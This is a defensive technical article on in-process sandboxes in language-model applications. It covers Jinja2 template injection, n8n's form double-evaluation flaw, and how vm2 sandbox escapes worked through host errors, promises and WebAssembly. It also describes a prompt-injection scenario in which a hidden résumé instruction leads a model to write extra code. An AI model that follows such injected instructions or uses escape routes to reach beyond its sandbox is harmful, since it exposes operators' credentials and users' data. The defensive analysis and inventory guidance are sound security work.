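# Sandbox escapes and template injection in language-model tools: vm2, Jinja2 and the limits of in-process sandboxes

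## Why applications built on language models run code they did not write

An application built on a language model uses ordinary software to collect a user's request, assemble a prompt, send it to the model and act on the reply, for example by looking up a record or filling in a web page. Many of these applications also evaluate text that their developers did not write, meaning that they carry it out as instructions instead of only storing or displaying it. The text may be a few lines of JavaScript that a customer typed into a workflow, a formula that the model wrote, or a template inside a downloaded model file. Often the evaluation takes place inside the running application, where only a sandbox written in JavaScript or Python separates the text from the application's files and passwords.

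### Processes, sandboxes and escapes

A process is a program in execution, together with the memory, open files and permissions that the operating system has granted it. The *Process overview* in the guide to xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system, describes the process as the unit of isolation, and each process has its own memory, which other processes cannot read or write. Watson (2021) notes in *The Process Model (1)* that the process is also the unit of privilege, so permissions generally belong to the process as a whole. The operating system enforces few boundaries within a process, so a function that the developer wrote and one that a stranger pasted in a minute ago run with the same rights. In an application of this kind, the host process is the running application with its memory, files, keys and network access.

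The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a sandbox as a restricted environment that keeps potentially malicious software from accessing any system resources except those it is authorised to use. The definition does not specify what enforces the restriction, which matters a great deal. In an in-process sandbox, the restricted code runs inside the host process, and a library or the language's interpreter enforces the limits without help from the operating system.

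Sandboxing is an old idea. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* includes a version in which software rewrites untrusted modules so that their memory accesses stay within bounds, all inside one application's address space. The JavaScript and Python sandboxes in language-model tools work at a higher level and try to control which objects and functions the code can reach. One of them, vm2, is a JavaScript library for Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript on servers. It runs untrusted code "within the same Node.js process" as the application, and its maintainers warn that researchers will probably find new ways to escape it.

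Java provides a precedent for that warning. NIST's glossary, in wording from 2000, gives the Java applet as a widely used example of sandboxed software. *Weird Machine Compositors* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) recounts how researchers found escapes and developers patched them for years before Oracle deprecated the SecurityManager, Java's built-in system of permission checks.

A sandbox escape happens when code inside a sandbox gains abilities that the sandbox was meant to deny. Code that escapes an in-process sandbox usually gains all the abilities of the host process. If the code came from an outsider, the result is remote code execution, which means that the outsider can run code of their choice on the server. Remote code execution can also happen without an escape, in an application that has no sandbox.

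How much an attacker gains from this depends on what the host process can access. Cohen and Fogel studied n8n, a platform that more than 230,000 organisations use to build automated workflows. It stores the credentials for every system a workflow connects to, including cloud accounts, databases and model providers, and encrypts them all with a single key. The process that evaluates users' expressions can read that key. Cohen and Fogel used one sandbox escape to obtain the key, then used the key to decrypt all the stored credentials. They also changed the stored address of a model provider so that every later request to it passed through a server they controlled. The workflows still completed normally. Because the altered address was stored in the database, it survived a restart, and fixing the sandbox later would not have restored the original address.

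Accounts of such flaws often cite CVE identifiers and CVSS scores. A CVE identifier is the public reference number that the MITRE corporation or an authorised partner assigns to a known vulnerability, as NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains. A CVSS score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, and current versions class 9.0 and above as critical. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* cautions that the score does not measure risk.

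### The features that evaluate outside text

Most of this evaluation is deliberate. It lets customers adapt a workflow without waiting for the vendor, and it makes a model more useful by letting it run calculations as well as describe them. Five features pass outside text to an evaluator.

| Feature | What the application evaluates | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Custom-function node: a step in a visual workflow that holds code | JavaScript or Python | Anyone with the right to edit the workflow |
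| Expression field: a setting that accepts a formula | A short expression, for instance one that picks a customer's name out of a form | Workflow authors, and sometimes visitors whose answers flow into the field |
| Prompt template: a reusable text with gaps | Placeholders and the expressions in them | Developers, users, or a model asked to draft the text |
| Chat template: the small program that turns a conversation into the text format a model expects | A template, usually in the Jinja2 language | Whoever published the model file |
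| Calculator or code interpreter | A formula or a whole program | The model, in reply to a user |

Some products isolate the evaluator from secrets more than others do. According to Cohen and Fogel's comparison of five automation platforms, the evaluator in n8n, Apache Airflow and Retool runs in the same process that holds the key protecting the stored credentials. Zapier runs its customers' code blocks in AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs functions outside the application's process.

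Deliberate features are hard to police because an attacker can use them as intended. Someone who attacks through an expression field simply writes an expression, and Cohen and Fogel point out that the attacker is indistinguishable from an ordinary workflow author until the expression runs.

### Template engines, with a name and a sum

Prompt templates and chat templates both rely on a template engine, a program that fills placeholders in a text with data and may evaluate expressions written in them. Web developers have used such engines for decades to produce pages and emails. In Jinja2, a widely used engine for Python, double curly braces mark the places where the engine has work to do:

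`Dear {{ name }}, you have {{ 3 + 4 }} messages.`

If the application supplies the name Ada, the engine looks up the name, computes the number 7, and produces "Dear Ada, you have 7 messages."

Suppose Ada enters `{{ 3 + 4 }}` as her name. If the application passes the name to the engine as data, the greeting will contain those same characters, which does no harm. If the application pastes her name into the template before giving it to the engine, the greeting will read "Dear 7". Slides from the University of Cagliari draw the same contrast. The second case is server-side template injection, in which the application treats outside text as part of the template, so the server evaluates the expressions in it.

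Besides harmless arithmetic, many template engines let expressions read object properties or call functions. An injected expression may therefore lead to remote code execution, depending on the engine and the objects the expression can reach.

In *Server-Side Template Injection* (2015), Kettle illustrated the problem with a marketing application that sends bulk email. The application could safely fill in each recipient's first name, but letting users customise the email meant letting them write the template. Kettle found that the flaw arises by accident, when a developer joins user input to a template, and by design, in wikis and content management systems that let users edit templates. He quoted the documentation of FreeMarker, a Java template engine, which told developers to treat templates as part of the source code. That rule is sound but hard to follow in a product that accepts templates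 from strangers.

MITRE's *CWE-1336*, the entry for template injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the standard advice, which is to use an engine with a sandbox or restricted mode. One of the cases it lists is a Python library for language models that built prompts from Jinja2 templates without such a mode. Using one reduces the danger but does not remove it. Kettle had already demonstrated escapes from template sandboxes built specifically to handle templates from users.

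### Users, model output and uploaded files

Outside text reaches an evaluator from users, the model, or uploaded files. Users are the familiar source, and while some have accounts and edit workflows, others only fill in a public form whose contents later pass through an expression field.

Model output is easy to overlook as a source of untrusted code because it appears to come from inside the application. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a web application that solves mathematical problems by sending the user's question to a model, running the code the model writes, and returning the result. An attacker can word a request so that the model writes code to encrypt a connected database or return its contents, and the application runs that code just as it would run a calculation. LangChain, a popular library for building such applications, had a flaw of this type in its calculator component,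 LLMMathChain. In Langroid, a framework for building agents, an attacker could induce an agent to place a malicious expression in a field that the data library pandas then evaluated. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) counts both among the flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a model.

The person typing to the model need not be the attacker. Models also read web pages, database records and documents, and a document can contain instructions. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) mentions hidden prompts in résumés, and a hiring tool shows how far one could travel:

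1. An applicant submits a résumé with a sentence in tiny white type, addressed to the model, asking it to add a particular step to any code it writes.
2. A recruiter asks the tool to rank the candidates by years of experience.
3. The application puts the text of the résumés into the prompt, where the hidden sentence sits beside the recruiter's request.
4. The model follows both and writes a short program that ranks the candidates and also carries out the extra step.
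5. The application runs the program with the rights of the host process.

The applicant has no account on the system, and the recruiter did nothing wrong. Cohen and Fogel use the term "trust laundering" for text passing through a workflow in this way. Each stage treats its input as no less trustworthy than its own surroundings, although nobody decided to trust the original text.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe an application that passed the model's reply straight to Jinja2 as a template. A user's prompt got the model to reply in template syntax, and the server ran an operating-system command as a result. They argue that the flaw was already in the application and that the model only carried the attacker's text to it.

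A better-behaved model can sometimes refuse the attack. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models in an application they built, using an attack that made the server send web requests rather than run code. The models differed substantially in how often they complied. But protection that depends on the model may disappear when someone changes the model, because the application itself is still as vulnerable as before.

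A file can also make an application run code without the model generating it. Ma and colleagues cite a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used model library, through which a crafted model file could run code while the library was loading it, before the model had produced any output. A chat template inside a model file also comes from whoever made the file, but the application evaluates it when formatting a conversation. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) examined 529 CVEs and found that 98 arose from features particular to language-model systems. Of those 98, 54 concerned the handling of resources such as model files, prompt templates and datasets.

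Ma and colleagues manually reviewed 2,888 vulnerabilities in open-source components and found 41 that an attacker could exploit only if a language model took part. Another 75 were in language-model software but needed no action by the model. In 20 of the 41, by far the largest group, the application ran code or expressions that the model had generated. Twenty-one of the 41 were rated critical. The sample is small and the researchers left out doubtful cases, so the proportions deserve more weight than the totals.

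*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. Code injection was the most frequent weakness, with 24 occurrences, including a template injection in spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to a text-processing library. The study found no new class of programming error. Ma and colleagues emphasise more what is distinctive about flaws that involve a model, but the two findings are broadly compatible, because the errors are old and the model gives outside text another way to reach them. Remedies that worked for web applications therefore still apply if developers treat the model's replies as outside text.

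### Evaluation and reach

When judging any of these systems, it helps to ask whether the application evaluates outside text and, if so, what that text can access.

Evaluation and reach need different fixes. In Ada's greeting, passing her name to the engine as data leaves no expression to contain. Cohen and Fogel found a less obvious evaluation problem in n8n's public forms, where a second round of evaluation ran expressions that visitors had typed as answers. The developers removed the second round, and the forms kept all their features. Reach depends on where the evaluator runs and what is beside it. Moving the evaluator into a separate worker, away from the keys, changes what an attacker gets without changing what users may write.

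Limiting what evaluated code can access does not remove the need for care about which text gets evaluated. Cohen and Fogel observe that even a perfect sandbox would let an injected expression read the workflow data that legitimate expressions need, and that data may well include another customer's message. Some products, such as custom-function nodes and code interpreters, have to evaluate outside text because running users' code is what they sell. Their builders can do little about that, but they can still limit what the code can access.

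## Finding every place where outside text is evaluated

A developer has to judge each evaluator separately, so the work begins with a complete list of them. For each one, the developer records who can write the text that reaches it and what its process can access.

### Listing the evaluators

Start by searching the source code for functions that run a string as code. These are the names most worth searching for in Node.js and Python:

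| Kind of evaluator | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Direct evaluation | `eval`, `new Function` | `eval`, `exec` |
| Contexts and in-process sandboxes | the `vm` module, vm2 | RestrictedPython |
| Template engines that accept a string | Handlebars `compile`, Nunjucks `renderString` | Jinja2 `Template` and `from_string`, Flask `render_template_string` |
| Expression libraries | expr-eval, JSONata | pandas `eval` and `query` |

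The search has to cover installed packages as well as the application's own code. The verification standard from OWASP, a web-security foundation, includes a requirement to avoid `eval()` and other dynamic code execution features. A developer who follows it may replace `eval` with a supposedly safe expression library. The library expr-eval was made for that purpose, but Cohen and Fogel report that it could still be broken, and that the flaw, CVE-2025-12735, spread through LangChain.js, the JavaScript version of LangChain, to thousands of applications. Many of their developers had probably never heard of expr-eval.

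A text search misses functions that the code calls under another name, but both Node.js and Python offer a check at run time. Node.js has a start-up option, `--disallow-code-generation-from-strings`, that makes `eval` and `new Function` throw an error, though it doesn't affect the `vm` module. Python can report every compilation and execution of code to an audit hook, a function that the developer registers. Running the test suite with one of these checks switched on will reveal evaluators that the search missed. The Python hook will also receive many irrelevant reports, because ordinary imports trigger it too.

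Users' workflows can also evaluate outside text, so an inventory of a workflow platform has to include them as well as the platform's source code. In the forum thread *How to correctly use $evaluateExpression*, an n8n user describes storing an expression as a string and evaluating it later inside a code step. In production, both the expression and its data were to come from earlier steps in the workflow. A search of n8n's own code would find the function but not this use of it.

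### Who can write the text, and what it can access

For each evaluator, a reviewer should trace the string back through each source to a person, a model or the publisher of a file. The guide *CWE-95* lists web requests, external services, databases, files and message queues as origins of untrusted text. Databases and queues only store text, so the trace should continue to whoever put the text there. If the string comes from a constant in the source code, only developers can change it, and the trace can stop there.

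Most text that reaches an evaluator has more than one writer. A workflow author may write most of an expression while a visitor supplies one word of it. The inventory should name the visitor, because the risk depends on the least trusted writer. If a model writes the text, the entry should also name everyone whose words can enter the model's prompt, which for the hiring tool described earlier means the applicants.

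Recording what evaluated text can reach takes two lists. The first covers what the application deliberately gives the text, such as the customer record that a formula is supposed to read. The second covers the environment variables, files, database connections and network routes available to the host process. An attacker gets everything on the first list even when the sandbox works, and gets the second list as well if it fails. Environment variables are easy to overlook and often contain keys, as in n8n, where one held the key that protects stored credentials.

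### Data and template source

Template engines need a closer look than `eval`, because a search result alone does not show whether outside text enters as data or, as in the unsafe version of Ada's greeting, as part of the template. In a support tool that puts a customer's ticket into a prompt, the two look like this:

```python
from jinja2 import Template

ticket = "My total is {{ 3 + 4 }}"   # a customer typed this

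# Before: the ticket becomes part of the template
Template("Summarise this ticket: " + ticket).render()
# Result: Summarise this ticket: My total is 7

# After: the ticket is data
Template("Summarise this ticket: {{ ticket }}").render(ticket=ticket)
# Result: Summarise this ticket: My total is {{ 3 + 4 }}
```

The first version gives the engine a different template for every customer, while the second always gives it the same template and passes the ticket separately. A reviewer therefore only needs to check that the template is a constant or a file that ships with the application. Python's `LiteralString` type can automate part of this check. If the team's rendering function accepts only a `LiteralString` as its template, a type checker will reject the first version before it runs.

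Escaping text for HTML does not prevent template injection. It rewrites angle brackets, ampersands and quotation marks to protect the reader's browser, but leaves curly braces unchanged. Filtering HTML tags does not prevent it either. The custom HTML field in n8n's forms does not support script elements, according to n8n's documentation, but the problem in that field came from expressions that ran on the server.

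### Double evaluation in n8n's forms

Passing text as data protects the application only if nothing evaluates the result afterwards. Two lines are enough to undo the protection:

```python
page = Template("Thank you, {{ name }}!").render(name="{{ 3 + 4 }}")
# Result: Thank you, {{ 3 + 4 }}!
Template(page).render()
# Result: Thank you, 7!
```

n8n's Form node, the workflow step that publishes a web form, contained this flaw until February 2026. Cohen and Fogel describe a form whose first page asks for a name and whose second page thanks the visitor by name. When the second page loaded, a function called `getNodeParameter` resolved the expression that the form's author had written and inserted the visitor's answer as plain text. Another function, `prepareFormFields`, then scanned the finished HTML for double curly braces and evaluated whatever it found between them. Ordinary names contain no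 curly braces, so the page worked. If a visitor typed an expression instead of a name, the server evaluated it. The visitor needed no login, because n8n's forms are public by design.

*CVE-2026-27493 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), classes it as second-order injection, meaning that the text does nothing on arrival and runs at a later stage. Cohen and Fogel argue that neither pass was vulnerable alone and that an audit of either would have found nothing. They are right about the first pass, but the second evaluates any expression it finds in finished text, so it depends on every earlier step having kept outside expressions out. A careful reviewer could have objected to that without knowing where the HTML came from.

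The mistake is also old. Some versions of Spring, a Java framework, evaluated expression tags twice (CVE-2011-2730). The guidance on expression injection from ZAP, a web-security scanner, describes this flaw.

The second evaluation pass may have entered n8n as a bug fix. The release notes for version 1.84.0 list "Resolve expressions in HTML fields" among the bug fixes for the Form node (n8n, 2025). Cohen and Fogel list every version from 1.0.0 as affected, so the connection is uncertain, but users did want the evaluation. In *Custom HTML form element does NOT evaluate expressions per PR #13755*, erockx complained that a form sent through n8n's Slack step displayed an expression exactly as typed. Since users can see missing evaluation as a bug, it makes sense to repeat the inventory whenever a dependency's release notes mention expressions, templates or formulas, even under "bug fixes".

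n8n and the researchers disagree about how much danger the flaw posed. Cohen (2026), in *Zero Click Unauthenticated RCE in n8n*, reported over 50,000 potentially vulnerable forms on the public internet and called forms that repeat a visitor's input a common pattern. n8n's own advisory, which appears in a public database as OSV's *n8n has Unauthenticated Expression Evaluation via Form Node* (2026), adds a condition: the field also had to begin with an equals sign. n8n argued that an author has no practical reason to type one there and would probably notice it. The CVSS score was 9.5, which is critical, but n8n rated the flaw High.

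Cohen's worked example includes the equals sign, although his summary of who was affected omits it. A scan can find public forms but can't determine how their fields are configured, so the 50,000 is better read as a count of forms worth checking than as an estimate of vulnerable ones. n8n makes the stronger argument about frequency, but that matters less to someone compiling an inventory, because one stray character in a workflow was enough to let strangers evaluate expressions on the server.

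n8n fixed the flaw by deleting the loop that looked for expressions in the finished HTML and no longer giving `prepareFormFields` the data it would need to evaluate one. Cohen and Fogel note that the first pass had already resolved every expression the author intended. Trying to strip curly braces from visitors' answers instead would have made the form's safety depend on recognising every way of writing an expression.

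### What a perfect sandbox would still leak

To run operating-system commands through the form, an attacker needed a second flaw that let an expression escape n8n's filter on expression syntax. According to n8n's advisory, an injected expression could otherwise reach only the data available to n8n expressions.

An expression inside the sandbox can still read a good deal of data. Cohen lists the workflow's data, the output of its other steps, and any environment variables that n8n makes available to expressions. Suppose a form looks up the visitor's order before thanking them, and the order record includes a note by staff. The form's author needs expressions that can read the record, so the sandbox has to allow them. A visitor who injects an expression can then make the thank-you page display the record, including the staff note. This can happen even when the sandbox is working correctly,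 because it restricts what an expression can do regardless of who wrote it.

ERPNext, an open-source business suite, rendered contract templates inside a Jinja2 sandbox, but the objects available to those templates included a function for querying the database. According to GCVE's *GHSA-HC98-XXM8-JFGJ* (2025), a user with the right to edit contract templates could use this function to leak information from the database. The attack didn't require escaping the sandbox, because the developers had made the function available inside it.

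Both applications could have claimed to meet OWASP's requirement *The application protects against template injection attacks*, which requires developers to sanitise or sandbox user input in templates. This is reasonable where a product has to evaluate what its users write, but it was the wrong remedy for n8n's form, which had no need to evaluate visitors' answers.

### Do processing steps launder trust?

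Cohen and Fogel see the form as one instance of a general pattern, the "trust laundering" mentioned earlier. In their example of a support workflow, a public form passes a query to a code step, a formatting step prepares the response, and a last step sends it using stored credentials. They describe the query as starting out as untrusted input, becoming "workflow data" and then "processed data", and ending up in a fully trusted request.

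A string in JavaScript or Python doesn't record who wrote it. Once n8n's first pass had joined the visitor's answer to the author's HTML, the second pass couldn't distinguish them. Perl has an optional mode that marks outside data and blocks its use in certain operations until the program has checked it, but JavaScript and Python have no built-in equivalent.

The support workflow, however, is weaker evidence than the Form node, which is the only case Cohen and Fogel work through where a lost label did the damage. Text becomes dangerous at a step that evaluates it, or at one where a model follows it as an instruction. In the support workflow, the credentials belong to the last step, and a query that only passes through ends up as words in an email. Cohen and Fogel's attacker alters that workflow only after gaining remote code execution, when lost labels hardly matter.

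Some steps do make input safer, such as converting an answer to a whole number or accepting only one of five menu choices, because the result cannot contain an expression. Text should keep the label of its least trusted writer until a step like this replaces the text. Trimming, formatting or storing it should not change the label.

Cohen and Fogel leave open whether their account extends to workflows that pass text through a language model. For an inventory, it is safer to assume that it does, because Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian saw Jinja2 evaluate a model's reply in one application. Such a reply should have the same label as the least trusted text in the model's prompt.

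### A worked inventory

This section uses a hypothetical support desk shared by several companies as its example. Customers open tickets through a public form, each company's administrators write formulas that route the tickets, and a language model drafts reports. The inventory below is ordered from most to least urgent.

The confirmation page comes first because anyone can write to it without an account and the second evaluation adds nothing to the product. Customers can influence the report code because their tickets enter the model's prompt, though someone taking a hasty inventory would probably list the model as the code's only writer. The last two evaluators run in the same host process as the first and can reach the same passwords, but they rank lower because of who can write to them.

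| Evaluator | Least trusted writer | What the text can read by design | What the host process holds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation page: a second evaluation of finished HTML | Any visitor, without a login | The whole ticket record, including staff notes | Database password, email key | Remove the second evaluation |
| Report builder: Python that the model writes | Anyone who can open a ticket, because tickets enter the prompt | Every company's tickets | Reporting password, cloud storage key | Move to a worker that receives one company's tickets and no keys |
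| Chat template in a downloaded model file | The file's publisher | The current conversation | Recent conversations, download token | Replace with a template that the team has reviewed, and render it in a worker |
| Routing formulas: an expression library | Administrators at each company | Fields of the ticket | Database password, email key | Replace with a menu of fixed comparisons |
| Reply emails: Jinja2 with a constant template | The product's own developers; ticket text enters only as data | Customer's name and ticket text | Database password, email key | Keep, and let a type checker confirm that the template stays constant |

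## How vm2 isolates JavaScript and how it has been escaped

Developers have often used vm2 to run customers' JavaScript inside Node.js applications. In *Sanddriller*, AlHamdan and Staicu (2023) surveyed 15 JavaScript sandboxes and found about 3.5 million downloads of vm2 in one week of October 2022, compared with about 37,000 for the runner-up. They were surprised that developers rarely chose sandboxes with stronger isolation. But those sandboxes usually exchange copies of data with the application, while vm2 lets the application and the sandboxed code work on the same objects. Sharing objects makes vm2 convenient, but it is also the source of most of its escapes.

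### Node's vm module and its separate realm

vm2 builds on `vm`, a module that ships with Node.js and runs code in what Node calls a context. Each context has its own global object and its own realm, which is a separate set of JavaScript's built-in objects, such as Object, Array and Function. Code in a new context can't see the application's variables. It also lacks the objects that Node adds to the language, such as `process`, which represents the running program. A short example shows that the two realms have different built-ins:

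```js
const vm = require("node:vm");
const list = vm.runInNewContext("[1, 2, 3]");

Array.isArray(list);     // true: it is a real array
list instanceof Array;   // false: it belongs to another realm's Array
```

Every ordinary JavaScript object inherits methods from another object, called its prototype. The last line gives `false` because this list's prototype comes from the new context's Array, while `instanceof` looks for the one from the application's Array. An object keeps its prototype when it crosses from one realm to another, as cmdresearch explains in *JS Sandbox Fundamentals*.

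Here an object left the context, which is harmless enough. Passing in one of the application's own objects is dangerous, because its prototype still belongs to the host realm. The prototype normally links to a constructor, the function that creates objects of that kind. That function's own constructor is `Function`, a built-in that compiles text into new functions. Code compiled by the host realm's `Function` runs in the host realm, where `process` gives access to the modules that read files and start programs. This escape uses only ordinary JavaScript and doesn't need a bug in Node.

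AlHamdan and Staicu show that even when nothing is passed into the context, code can start from the context's own global object and follow its prototypes out to the host realm. A new realm changes what code can find by name, but it doesn't restrict what the code can reach by following links between objects. Node's documentation accordingly warns against running untrusted code with `vm`.

### What vm2 adds to a context

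vm2 tries to turn the separate realm into a security boundary. It does so in four steps:

1. It creates a new context with the `vm` module, which gives the untrusted code a realm of its own.
2. It puts a proxy in front of each object that crosses between the realms. A proxy is a JavaScript object that stands in front of another and intercepts operations on it, such as reading a property or calling a function.
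3. It replaces `require`, the function that loads modules, with a version that checks each request against the developer's settings. vm2 has two kinds of sandbox: VM, which offers no `require` at all, and NodeVM, which can offer one.
4. It rewrites the untrusted source before running it, so that errors pass through a cleaning function before the untrusted code can handle them.

Suppose an application gives the sandbox a `customer` object with a method that returns the customer's orders. The sandboxed code receives a proxy for `customer`. Reading the method returns another proxy, and calling it returns the list of orders, also wrapped in a proxy. In a second post of the same series, cmdresearch describes this wrapping as recursive and notes that the proxies also block Function and related constructors. Numbers and strings can pass into the sandbox without a proxy because they have no properties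 of their own that lead back to the host.

Errors need separate treatment because they can reach sandboxed code without any function returning them. vm2 therefore changes each `catch` clause, roughly as follows:

```js
// What the user wrote
try { total = addUp(orders); } catch (e) { report(e); }

// What vm2 runs, simplified
try { total = addUp(orders); } catch (e) { e = handleException(e); report(e); }
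```

vm2's maintainers compare the result with Node's own module using a one-line program that follows the route through Function. Under `vm` it shuts down the whole application. Under vm2 it fails with an error, because the Function that it reaches belongs to the sandbox's realm, where `process` does not exist.

### Why one host object is enough

For this to work, no unwrapped host object may reach sandboxed code. Even an empty array or an error message from the host realm is enough for an escape, because sandboxed code can use it to reach the host's Function constructor and then do anything the host process can do. AlHamdan and Staicu call such an object a foreign reference, and they found one behind each of the 15 earlier vm2 escapes they studied, usually because of a bug in the proxy layer.

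Meeting the condition isn't quite enough either, because a proxy can pass on an operation that it should have refused. GitLab's public vulnerability database includes a 2026 example in its *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package*. Sandboxed code could reach the host's Object prototype only through a proxy, but the proxy forwarded writes to the original. Almost every object in the application inherits from that prototype, so the sandboxed code could change the behaviour of code elsewhere in the application. This kind of tampering is called prototype pollution.

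The vm2 maintainers have to find every way that JavaScript, Node or the underlying V8 engine can pass an object to sandboxed code, including ways that later versions will introduce, because an attacker needs only one that they missed. The known escapes fall into a few groups according to where the unwrapped object came through.

### Exceptions and their causes

vm2 deliberately let sandboxed code use a few methods of the `process` object. In one early escape, calling one of these methods incorrectly made Node throw a host-realm error, which vm2 did not wrap.

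By 2023 vm2 sent caught errors through `handleException`, but an attacker could raise a new host error inside that function. The maintainers fixed this in version 3.9.17, and vm2's *Releases* credits SeungHyun Lee of KAIST Hacking Lab with the discovery.

The 2026 version of the problem involved an error's `cause`, a property added to JavaScript in 2022 to let an error point to whatever led to it. According to GitLab, `handleException` cleaned errors that contained groups of other errors, but ignored `cause`. If the application threw an error whose cause was a host object, sandboxed code could catch the error and reach the object through that property. The reporter had noticed that the function didn't clean causes, although vm2's own security documentation said it did.

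GitLab lists two ways to bypass the fix. In one, the same group of errors appeared twice during a single cleaning pass, and vm2 returned it the second time without cleaning it. In the other, sandboxed code called a promise's handler indirectly, which skipped a check that vm2 applied only to direct calls.

### Promises

A promise is an object representing a result that will arrive later. Code attaches one callback for success and one for failure, and the failure callback receives the error directly. No `catch` clause is involved, so rewriting those clauses has no effect. vm2 instead gives the sandbox its own version of Promise, whose methods clean values before passing them to callbacks.

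CVE-2026-22709, disclosed in January 2026, bypassed vm2's replacement for `Promise` in version 3.10.0. When code calls an `async` function, V8 creates the promise from the realm's original `Promise`, even if vm2 has replaced it. A callback could therefore receive an error from the function that vm2 had not cleaned. In this case, the error came from a failure while formatting a stack trace, the list of function calls that led to an error. Such a failure produces an error that belongs to the host realm.

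AlHamdan and Staicu had already found that infinite recursion combined with a request for a stack trace could make Node create unwrapped host exceptions inside a `vm` context. They traced the behaviour to a 2019 change in Node's code. Proxies could not intercept these exceptions, because the sandboxed code had called only its own functions and nothing had visibly crossed between the realms. They reported the problem to the Node team, who replied that `vm` carries no security guarantee and that the flaw lay in the sandboxes.

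The Node team's answer was consistent with its documentation, but vm2's maintainers still had to work around engine behaviour they did not control. They restricted access to stack traces, which AlHamdan and Staicu describe as a cumbersome fix that also interferes with legitimate code. Host errors from stack-trace formatting were still causing escapes more than four years later.

### Built-in methods that return host objects

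Some built-in methods normally return host objects. GitLab describes a 2026 escape that used `__lookupGetter__`, an old JavaScript method that retrieves the function behind a computed property. HackingPassion's blog post *vm2 sandbox escape* explains that each realm has its own version of the method and that vm2 could expose the host's version to sandboxed code. The sandboxed code combined this version with Buffer (Node's class for raw bytes) and an error that Node raises for an argument of the wrong type to get the constructor of a host error.

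A later reporter complained that at least four earlier reports had relied on obtaining the same host functions, and added, "Yet it was never patched". The reporter had reached them through the console's output streams in NodeVM's default configuration. The maintainers had been blocking individual ways to reach these functions, but code that found another way could still use them.

In 2023, Takeshi Kaneko found that the proxies themselves leaked an object. JavaScript's specification requires the engine to create a new array during certain proxy operations, and that array belonged to the host realm. Choosing more carefully which of the application's objects to wrap would not have prevented the leak, because the array did not exist until the proxy ran. The maintainers fixed it in version 3.9.18.

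### WebAssembly and CVE-2026-26956

WebAssembly is a compact binary format for programs that V8 can run alongside JavaScript. Recent versions let a WebAssembly program catch JavaScript errors through a feature called JSTag. vm2 exposed this feature to sandboxed code, and errors caught this way involved no JavaScript `catch` clause for vm2's rewriting step to change.

OSV's *VM2 Has a WASM Sandbox Escape* (2026) describes the result, CVE-2026-26956, with a severity score of 9.8. The sequence was roughly this:

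1. Sandboxed code made Node produce a host error while formatting a stack trace.
2. A WebAssembly program caught the error inside V8's own C++ code, below the level at which vm2 operates.
3. The program returned the error to JavaScript as an ordinary function result.
4. vm2 had no check on results that arrived in this way, so the sandboxed code received an unwrapped host object.

The escape didn't depend on anything the application did. Version 3.10.5 fixed it, and vm2 now removes JSTag from the sandbox. Developers who don't need WebAssembly can also set a vm2 option that blocks its compilation.

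The advisory understated who was at risk. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026), dated 5 May, still has "Node 25 only" in its title. Researchers at Socket, which makes security tools for open-source packages, tested more combinations of vm2 and Node versions. In *Socket Releases Free Certified Patches for Critical vm2 Sandbox Escape*, Jiang, Fleischer and Ghebremichael report that the flaw affected vm2 versions 0.2.2 to 3.10.4 and also worked on Node 24.15.0 and any other version that exposes JSTag. Socket had the GitHub advisory updated. Until then, a company running Node 24, a long-term support release, could have read the title and decided it didn't need to act.

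The affected versions include vm2 0.2.2, which is years older than JSTag, the WebAssembly feature used to escape it, so its developers could not have overlooked the feature. The old releases became vulnerable when Node added JSTag, without any change to vm2 itself.

### Engine changes in Node.js 26

A new feature in Node 26 lets a WebAssembly program pause while it waits for a promise. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47210* (May 2026) described how the resulting promises could bypass vm2's protection of the `finally` method, which runs a callback whether a promise succeeds or fails. A host error then reached code that the attacker controlled. The maintainers removed the two functions that gave access to the feature, but another WebAssembly function, `compileStreaming`, soon provided a way round the fix.

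A third escape needed only ordinary promises, not WebAssembly. V8 keeps internal markers that record whether certain built-in methods have been altered, so that it can use a faster path when they haven't. vm2 alters the methods of Promise. According to GitLab's entry, V8 applied this alteration differently in Node 26 and failed to update the marker, so `finally` used the faster path and skipped vm2's checks.

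These cases mean that upgrading Node also changes the vm2 sandbox. Postponing upgrades isn't a good answer, since they also fix security flaws in Node. Operators have to test each combination of Node and vm2 versions and check for new vm2 advisories before deploying it. AlHamdan and Staicu saw the same dependence on versions in older releases, where one of their vm2 escapes worked on Node 15.12 and 16.12 but failed on 14.15.

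### SandDriller's search for escapes

AlHamdan and Staicu built SandDriller to find escapes automatically. They started from 46,606 small programs that browser and language developers use to test JavaScript engines, reasoning that these cover obscure features that sandbox authors forget. SandDriller inserts a check wherever a new object might enter the sandbox, such as after a function call, at the start of a `catch` clause or among a function's arguments. The check follows every property it can reach from that object and looks for signs of the host realm. If it finds one, SandDriller tries to demonstrate an escape by using the object to change something outside the sandbox.

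The researchers also made variants of the test programs, using a pattern found in nine of 27 known escapes. They ran the collection against six sandboxes on three versions of Node, and reported 13 distinct security problems across their whole study. They reported four vm2 escapes, including CVE-2021-23449, which exploited JavaScript's `import` function.

SandDriller recorded only 82 security violations in about 300,000 runs on vm2, and several of them probably had the same cause. A development team could run an ordinary test suite for years without encountering one. More than half of the runs ended in an error or timed out, often because the test needed something the sandbox did not provide, so much of the language went untested.

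Only one of the six sandboxes, ses, produced no escape. It freezes JavaScript's built-in objects so that code cannot change them, and more programs failed or timed out in it than in any of the others. This is some evidence in favour of stricter sandboxes, but AlHamdan and Staicu say that their tool cannot prove a sandbox has no escapes. They also tried some of their findings on SandTrap, a separately developed sandbox, and three worked there too.

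### NodeShield's test on 29 escapes

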